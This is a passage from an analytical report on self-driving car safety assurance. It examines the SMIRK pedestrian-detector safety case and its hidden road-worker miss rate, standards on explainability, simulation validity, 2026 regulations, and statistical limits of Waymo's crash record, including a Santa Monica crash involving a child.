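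When the networks miss an obstacle that the safety program has detected, Perception Simplex can only bring the car to a full stop. Synergistic Simplex is less abrupt. Its safety program first sends the networks the limit that their plan breaks and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety program's check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the safety program takes over with an action it has already verified. The car therefore follows a plan that has passed the check or is safe by design, provided that the check is correct, a safe action always exists and the car is operating in conditions the safety program was designed for.

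Bansal and colleagues also let the safety program use the networks' lane detection, so the car doesn't have to stop for objects outside its lane. Safety standards normally forbid a verified system from relying on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues justify an exception by treating lane detection as independent of obstacle detection, because neither uses the other's output. But both use the same sensor data, so glare or fog could make them fail at once, much like the two sensors above.

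Such an override can also make a crash or near miss harder to interpret, because the car's behaviour may come from the fixed rule rather than the network. The section on CW-Net discusses an example in which a car stopped for a cyclist.

Fog also limits the safety program, because its geometric proof assumes that the lidar receives usable reflections. The car still has to detect when it doesn't. That check can be fairly simple for lidar, since the road surface should return some laser light from a known range of distances. If reflections from beyond 25 m disappear, the car can slow down until it can stop within 25 m. A camera-only system could similarly estimate how far ahead it can still make out lane markings, but it would need a network to do so. 试驾备忘录 reports that Tesla's version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, adjusts its speed control for bad weather. Slowing down early would at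 least help in the crashes where the alert came too late for the driver, if the software recognises the bad weather in time.

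## SMIRK: a published safety case for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system. Its developers published the code, the training pictures, the test results and the full argument that its neural network is safe enough for its purpose, so outsiders can check their work. Tesla's test figures, by contrast, may never become public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the two-year Swedish project behind the system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, so it has no crash record, but it does show what engineers can establish about a perception network before release.

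### One pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK brakes at full force when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary code calculates how long the car will take to reach them. If that time is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera picture to YOLOv5s, a small version of the YOLO detector with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector finds a pedestrian, another network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few fixed rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the object passes every check.

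The operational design domain is limited to single-lane country roads between open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

The developers identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do nothing about sudden full braking. SMIRK therefore leaves the driver in control when the software rejects an object, which only makes sense in a car with a driver.

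They then set limits for the network. It had to detect pedestrians within 80 m at least 93% of the time, and could miss at most 7% within 50 m. It could make at most one false detection per 1,000 pictures. To limit misses in a row, it could miss the pedestrian no more than once in 99% of five-picture sequences, each covering half a second.

The 93% target comes from AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives "an accuracy of at least 0.93" as an example of a requirement. Borg and colleagues adopted the number and confirmed by experiment that SMIRK could reach it, but this doesn't show that the target is strict enough. The target is also well below the 99% that Fraunhofer gives as a normal expectation for pedestrians.

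### Eight figures in a simulator

The simulator had eight human figures: three women and three men in casual or office clothes, a boy, and a male road worker. The developers ran each figure through the same 616 scenarios, which varied in speed, direction and distance. They also had a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder cross the road, and the car was not supposed to brake for these.

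Borg and colleagues trained the detector on two of the men, one of the women and the cylinder. They held back the woman in business clothes, the boy, the road worker, the cube and the pyramid for the final tests. This is a harder test than randomly splitting one set of pictures into training and test data, because none of the held-back figures appears in the training data. But all the pictures show the same kind of road, field and sky, and the researchers acknowledge that almost nothing varies except the clouds.

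If the road in the training pictures is empty except for pedestrians, a network can succeed by detecting anything on it. The developers found that they had to add pictures of the cylinder before the detector could tell pedestrians from simple shapes. Real roads also have dogs, bins, signs and shadows, and Borg and colleagues say it remains an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data.

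SMIRK checks for unfamiliar input with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into far fewer numbers and then rebuilds it from them. The autoencoder tends to rebuild familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects any object whose rebuilt picture differs too much from the original. The check was unreliable at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects within 10 m. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in every later picture, so one mistaken rejection can cause a long run of misses.

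### The road worker

Engineers from a partner company that had not helped to develop the network ran the final tests on 208,884 pictures:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
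| Five-picture sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made twice the allowed number of false detections, so the safety case depends on the check. The check cut false detections from 330 to 23, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but they tested sequences of misses against a limit of 3%, while the written requirement sets it at 1%. The complete system's result was 2.3%, so it does not meet the requirement as written.

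The results by subgroup show whom the check rejected:

| Group | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Males | 54 | 2,600 |
| Females | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 m away, beyond the range the requirements cover. The result for males stands out, but each group in these pictures consists of a single pedestrian, and the only man is the road worker. In the developers' earlier tests, which used a man in business casual clothes, the check raised the number of missed males only from 99 to 109. The check therefore seems to have had trouble with the worker's appearance rather than with men in general, perhaps because work clothes look unlike anything in the training pictures.

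Almost all of the worker's misses were within 50 m. Because every figure went through the same scenarios, about a third of the 92,000 pictures in that range should show the worker. That implies a miss rate of about 8.5%, above the 7% limit. This isn't visible in the overall rate of 3.2%, and Borg and colleagues don't comment on it. They identify children as the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK meets the limits for them.

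Tests of the whole system didn't reveal the problem either. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian was already too close for the car to stop, so the collisions were not perception failures. The worker appeared in four scenarios, each run twice, the second time with small random changes, and the car never hit the worker. But if each of these eight runs had an independent 8.5% chance of a wrong rejection, all eight would still succeed about half the time.

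### From evidence to a safety case

Hawkins and colleagues divide the argument for a machine-learning component into six stages, from defining its role in the system to installing it. Each stage has a template that links a claim to smaller claims, and those to evidence. SMIRK's version rests on 34 documents, data sets and other items. In outline, it runs as follows:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
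| The requirements capture what safety demands of the network | Formal reviews by engineers from the partner organisations |
| The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Generation scripts, code reviews and automated checks |
| The developers chose and trained the network sensibly | Development log and internal tests |
| The network meets its requirements on new pictures | The final tests by the partner company |
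| It works as part of the whole system | 38 simulated scenarios, each repeated with random changes |
| The system responds safely to its errors | The check for unfamiliar input, with the driver as a fallback |

The layout shows which claims a problem weakens. The road worker's results weaken the claim about new pictures. They also weaken the last claim, because the check meant to contain errors caused most of the misses.

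Borg and colleagues claim only that their evidence is sufficient for this network in this simulated domain. They state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they haven't systematically analysed how their argument would apply to real vehicles. Their safety case also excludes deliberate attacks and people who are sitting or lying on the road. Despite these limits, the companies involved were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the published version largely conceals who contributed what.

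### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team asked to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to think it is. She would rather engineers start by looking for ways the system could cause harm.

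The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

SMIRK shows milder signs of the same problem. Its developers expected the detector to have trouble with small and distant children, and they followed up on that weakness, but not on a larger weakness shown in the next rows of the same table. Their log of known errors includes children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the worker.

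Defenders reply that bias affects any assessment a developer writes, and that a safety case at least sets out the claims and assumptions for others to challenge. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on risk. Some safety engineers also want each case to list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and show how the developer dealt with each one. AMLAS has related safeguards, including a log of erroneous behaviour and tests independent of development.

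These replies are persuasive only if somebody outside the project tries to find fault. SMIRK's final testers had not built the network, but they belonged to the same project and accepted the pooled results. Because SMIRK's tables are public, anyone can find the problem with the road worker. Commercial safety cases are mostly confidential, so outside scrutiny depends on a regulator or a hired assessor.

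### What the standards require on explainability

Neither of SMIRK's networks produces explanations for its outputs, and the safety case doesn't supply any. The developers gave interpretability medium priority. They chose a simple accuracy measure so that an assessor could follow the argument, which makes the test easier to understand but doesn't make the networks any more interpretable.

AMLAS permits this. It always requires targets for performance and robustness, but it requires interpretability only where the developer can link it to safety. Priyadershi (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, searched AMLAS and three other documents for demands for explanatory evidence, and Pavlitska and colleagues also compared how standards treat the limitations of neural networks. The main documents for road vehicles differ considerably:

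| Document | Subject | Position on explainability |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Safety cases for machine-learning components | Required where it affects safety |
| ISO 26262 | Harm caused by faults, such as a broken camera cable | No explicit mention of deep neural networks |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault, such as a working camera dazzled by the sun | No explicit mention of deep neural networks, but developers must look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour |
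| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | Safety claims need rigorous justification, which may or may not include explanations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | A safety-related property in its own right |

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, goes furthest. According to Priyadershi, its suggested techniques include counterfactual analysis, which identifies what would have had to be different for the output to change. But ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) states that the document doesn't cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so a developer still has to decide how much explanation is enough.

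The same document leaves open where a number like SMIRK's 93% should come from. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the document for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the network, and argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under some conditions.

Pavlitska and colleagues (2026) assessed five weaknesses of neural networks, both as causes of accidents and as vulnerabilities to attack. In the assessment of attacks, they rated the risk from failure on unfamiliar data and from weak robustness as high, and the risk from lack of explainability as medium. They consider it "not directly hazardous", but say that it limits validation and can hide failures from the people responsible for finding them. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgment, not on incident data.

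The road worker fits this description. The test results alone are enough to reveal the problem, and opacity didn't make the check reject the worker. But the results don't show whether the clothing, the colours or something else did, so a developer would have to find out by experiment, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN.

### When a simulated failure counts

All of SMIRK's evidence comes from one simulator, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that a simulator may need its own assurance or approval process. SMIRK's developers simplified the simulation by giving every pedestrian the same radar reflection and every simple shape the reflection of a sphere, and they accept that more realistic reflections might have changed the system test results. In earlier work, some of them ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

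A simulated failure is often more useful than a simulated success because engineers can try to reproduce it. If a simulated car fails to brake for a road worker, they can repeat the scene on a test track with a dummy in work clothes. If the real car also fails, they have found a real weakness. If it brakes, the simulator's graphics may have caused the failure. A success gives them nothing so specific to check, and thousands of successes may all depend on the same unrealistic detail.

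Matching results on real and simulated images can be misleading if the network relies on different features in each. It might choose the same steering angle in both cases, but base it on lane markings in the real image and on an oddity in the sky in the simulated one. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test for this.

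For each picture, their software searches for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The places where the pixels change most form a map, M, of what the output depends on. The software divides the maps for a real picture and its simulated counterpart into a 16 by 16 grid and compares them cell by cell:

difference = (1/256) × Σ (M_real − M_simulated)²

A small difference suggests that the network used similar parts of both pictures.

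The researchers paired 96 real road pictures with simulated versions from ten image generators, and ran three networks on them: one for steering, one for the drivable area and one for lane lines. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons, or 14.8%, the simulated picture ranked well on appearance and on agreement between outputs but badly on the maps. If the two rankings were unrelated, we would expect 13.5%. So a good match in appearance and output was almost no guide to whether the network was using the same evidence.

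However, "good" is relative here, because many of the generated pictures were poor. For lane lines, the average agreement between real and simulated outputs was only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and one of the examples featured for high agreement scored 0.20. The study therefore shows that outputs and maps can diverge, but its 14.8% does not estimate how often a good simulator misleads engineers.

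In a more convincing part of the study, Safaei and colleagues trained a copy of the steering network to take a shortcut by reading a small corner patch whose brightness indicated the correct steering angle. They trained another copy with an uninformative patch, so it had to keep using the road. Both copies matched the original network's steering equally well, so comparing outputs couldn't distinguish them, but comparing maps could. The first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, and it differed from the original's map 2.1 times as much as the second copy's map did.

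This control worked only for steering, and the maps are themselves post-hoc explanations. When the researchers produced the maps with another method, the two sets of scores agreed closely for the drivable area but hardly at all for steering or lane lines. Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend using the comparison to flag suspicious simulations for human review, and say that a good score is not evidence of safety. Applying the comparison to SMIRK would require real images that match the simulated ones.

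### What the law required in late 2026

The UN's forum for harmonising vehicle rules adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two parallel texts, a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that countries with other systems can write into their own law. UN Regulations adopted in June usually take effect the following January, so this one was probably not yet in force in early December.

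According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after release. Both drafts rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs record of the negotiations. This avoids having to define a pass mark for every road, but it relies heavily on the judgment of whoever reviews the safety case. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules are a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

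In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) describes the approach as technology-neutral and based on performance. A manufacturer can therefore use an opaque network if it can make the case that the vehicle is safe.

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before companies can sell it. A 2022 EU regulation sets out how this works for fully automated driving, including an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and reporting after release. The EU's AI Act mostly doesn't apply to cars directly, although Pavlitska and colleagues, among others, cite it as a source of transparency duties for self-driving cars. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when writing vehicle rules.

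Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so at the end of 2026 much of the detail was still to come.

The United States does not approve vehicles before they are sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a safety recall. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none sets a minimum share of pedestrians that a detector must find. The Global Technical Regulation has no legal force in the US unless NHTSA turns it into a federal rule. States can add conditions, as California does with its permits, but no federal law required a company to show anyone a safety case like SMIRK's before putting a driverless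 car on the road. Much of the public evidence about American robotaxis therefore comes from their record in traffic.

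## Waymo's crash record: what millions of miles can establish

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. On its public safety hub, Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below follow from the hub's rates and percentages:

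| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

These figures measure the safety of the whole service, including perception, the planner, fixed rules and the remote staff who respond to requests from the cars. They can't show which part was at fault in a crash, or how often perception failed without causing one.

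### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Operators of driverless cars have had to report much more minor collisions than human drivers do. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph, and few drivers would call the police about those. The hub therefore focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which are more likely to appear in the records for both Waymo and human drivers.

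To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would wrongly look twice as bad if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

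The next step is to adjust for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average rate is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, its rate should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. Waymo makes this adjustment using small map squares. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

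Waymo corrects the any-injury benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments in this way.

Waymo also filters its own crashes, counting only those in which something touched the robotaxi, because police records don't list vehicles that nobody hit. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash isn't in the table. A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms the injury. Waymo marks it "unknown" until it has the report, so the count of three could rise.

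### The insurance institute's estimate

For a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied the crashes that all operators of self-driving cars reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes with a person driving, they had 736 crashes left. They read the operator's description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They always counted a crash if an airbag inflated, but not if the only damage was a scraped sensor, even an expensive one.

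Only 159 of the 736 crashes passed, even with the doubtful cases included, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the comparison covers only Waymo because operators have to report crashes but not mileage, and no other company publishes enough data to calculate a rate.

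The 68% reduction covers every crash worth reporting, including those that only dent a door, while Waymo's 82% covers only crashes with injuries. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's. To account for underreporting, Waymo raises the human crash rate to include unreported crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues lowered Waymo's rate by leaving out crashes that people wouldn't report.

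The close agreement hides a large difference in San Francisco. This table compares the human injury-crash rates, per million miles, behind the two studies:

| City | IIHS study | IIHS rate with unreported crashes added (÷ 0.68) | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

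In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times the IIHS rate. Much of this gap is probably geographic, because the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Police reporting may also vary between cities, which Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests as a reason the IIHS study found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix.

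Waymo's headline number depends heavily on the San Francisco benchmark. In a September 2026 statement, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury, counting one for each injury crash avoided. About 500 of the 841 are in San Francisco. With a human rate of 1.87 there, the total would fall to about 440, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 71%. Waymo's cars would still do much better than human drivers, even though that rate is probably too low for a fleet that works mostly in the densest streets.

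### Objections and replies

Robotaxis often travel empty, which makes injuries less likely when they crash. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants. Of these, 81% were in crashes that damaged only property, compared with 55% of the occupied cars. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes across all operators involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The figure for occupied robotaxis alone was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

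Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of the benefit, but says that its injury figures also include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an inflated airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and the 68% in the IIHS study supports it because that figure doesn't depend on injuries. Jang's 42% also concerns how severe a crash is once it has happened, so it can't simply be subtracted from Waymo's crash rates.

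Another complaint is that the average human driver sets a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues themselves write that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a driverless car "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change existing traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

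A study of 25 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo had a lower crash rate than ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, while Cruise, a rival that has since stopped operating robotaxis, had a much higher one. Waymo's record therefore doesn't show how safe driverless cars are in general.

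To match Waymo's injury-crash rate, a careful driver would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. Some people may be that safe, but excluding drunk and distracted drivers from the benchmark probably wouldn't lower its crash rate enough to match Waymo's. RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock cited figures in 2016 showing that alcohol, distraction and fatigue together played a part in at most 54% of fatal crashes.

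Critics can also object that the companies write the crash reports. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions and compared its answers with the separate coded fields on each form. The coded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model, working from the company's wording, recognised only 7 of them. The IIHS researchers also relied on these descriptions when they judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes. That judgment is weaker evidence than the number of crashes, which depends less on how a company describes them.

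The coded fields do support the claim that driverless cars are struck more often than they strike others in the more serious rear-end crashes. Jang found that they struck another car only 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Human drivers as a group do both equally often, since every two-car rear-end crash has one of each. Abrupt braking could also lower a car's ratio by causing others to hit it more often. But Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although with only 13 such crashes the true rates could be equal.

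Crash rates don't count harm that occurs without a collision. Yarin and Anand (2026), two former safety managers at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that the safety of riders and people at the kerb needs its own measures. A robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus, a failure discussed in the next section, also doesn't appear in the hub's figures unless it hits something.

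A randomised trial, like the breast-screening trial described later, would remove many of these doubts by choosing at random which trips went to robotaxis. Waymo's figures come from ordinary service, so they depend on the adjustments being right.

### What no crashes in *n* miles can prove

The hub reports "100% fewer" serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because Waymo had none in those cities. This result is stronger evidence where Waymo drove more miles.

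Suppose a car has a true rate of r crashes per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a crash is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If r is high, a long run without a crash would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which that luck would have a probability below 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The highest rate still compatible with the record is therefore

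r = 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. Here it is for the three cities, with rates per million miles:

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Upper bound on Waymo's rate | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's true rate is very probably at least 70% below the benchmark. The evidence from Austin is borderline. In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes, so the 100% reduction there is weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

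Across all five cities, chance is unlikely to explain the low number of injury crashes. There were 183, compared with 1,024 expected, and luck could plausibly have moved the count by only about 26 either way. Any remaining doubt about injuries is mostly about the benchmark. The estimate for serious crashes is less certain because there were only three. That count is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

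### Deaths are a different matter

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. The equivalent for reported injuries is only 3.9 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

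Waymo has now almost reached that distance, mostly by carrying passengers, but the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. The hub doesn't list deaths separately, but at least one crash was fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another vehicle. The robotaxi hardly caused that death, but the human benchmark includes such crashes, so Waymo's record has to include them too.

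Each fatal crash raises the upper bound. For 271.3 million miles it would be:

| Fatal crashes | Upper bound, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

With even one fatal crash, the record can't show that Waymo's rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That benchmark isn't ideal, though, because it counts people killed instead of vehicles involved and covers all American roads, including freeways. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. One fatal crash would leave the upper bound on Waymo's rate below 2.2, but two would put it just above, so the conclusion isn't secure. Waymo itself states that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

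More precise claims need far more driving. For a fleet with a true death rate of λ and a human rate of H, Kalra and Paddock give the mileage needed as

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance that the data will reveal a real difference. The required distance is 11 billion miles if the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, and about 1.1 billion if it is twice as safe. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had reached 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so it has been adding roughly 100 million every six months. At that pace, reaching 1.1 billion would take about four more years. The human death rate may also change during that time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

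In the meantime, Waymo offers simulations as evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. One would expect the first result from any sober driver who obeys the speed limit. The second is more informative, but both depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces what the sensors would have recorded and how the other driver would have reacted.

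Serious injuries are a more direct guide to the risk of death. A car that has 95% fewer serious crashes probably has fewer fatal ones too. But a rare failure at high speed could kill people without adding much to the injury count.

### One record, many versions of the system

The formulas assume that the rate stays the same for all n miles, but Waymo's changes because the company keeps changing the software. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, cars running it would have about 13 in 10 million miles instead of 7, and the hub's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. Data on deaths would be even less informative, since 10 million miles without one gives an upper bound on the death rate of 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the national rate.

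Waymo replies that recent software dominates the record because mileage has grown quickly, and roughly a third of the total does date from the first half of 2026. It also points out that studies of other safety technology, such as automatic braking, routinely combine different versions and even different manufacturers. For a new release, Waymo relies on pre-deployment tests and its safety case. The crash record can show that this process has worked so far, but not that the next release is safe. Because the network is opaque, nobody can check the release's safety by reading what changed in it either.

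The same difficulty applies to new conditions. With data to June 2026, the hub still covered only surface streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles to compare. It covered five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow, although by July the company was serving more than ten cities. In August Waymo was about to start driverless testing on freeways in Dallas and was adapting its sixth-generation system to a new vehicle. A crash at 65 mph is far more likely to kill than one at 25 mph, so a low injury rate on city streets is weak evidence about deaths on freeways.

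### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA describes the crash in its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened investigation PE26001. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported that the injuries were minor.

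One more minor-injury crash barely changes a rate based on 183 of them, and the rate can't show whether the car drove well in this crash. Waymo instead compared the car with a simulated human driver. It said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that according to its model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

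Waymo calls this modelled driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Engineers reconstruct the scene, replace the robotaxi with a simulated person who is sober and already looking in the right direction, and calculate when that person would react and how hard they would brake. Using NIEON as the benchmark partly addresses the complaint about low standards. Waymo had argued in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that comparing its system only with drivers at their worst would be too easy a test.

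The result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. If both cars were going 17 mph and braked at 7 m/s², the robotaxi, which hit the child at 6 mph, started braking about 3.6 m before the point of contact, and the simulated driver, who hit at 14 mph, started about 1.3 m before it. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3 m difference in 0.3 seconds, so a simulated driver who reacted that much sooner would have done as well as the robotaxi. People's reaction times vary by more than that, and outsiders don't have the recording or settings needed to rerun the comparison.

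The starting speed matters even more. A careful person who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have been driving at 12 mph. If the modelled driver takes one second to react, a car starting at 17 mph hits the child at 14 mph, while a car starting at 12 mph stops about 1.5 m short of a child who appears at the same distance. A comparison that begins when the child appears, with the car already at 17 mph, leaves out the choice of speed, which would have made the most difference.

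NHTSA is investigating that decision, including whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, how it is meant to behave there, and whether it keeps to speed limits. The NTSB has opened its own investigation. NHTSA's opening document doesn't state when perception first detected the child or whether the planner had a rule for slowing down near schools. Outsiders can't tell from the published facts whether perception, the planner or a fixed rule was at fault, or whether the car could reasonably have done better.

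## Waymo's school-bus and closed-lane failures

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove illegally past school buses that had stopped for children and into freeway lanes closed for construction, apparently without hitting anyone. Waymo changed its software after both kinds of failure, but both happened again.

### From Atlanta to the first recall

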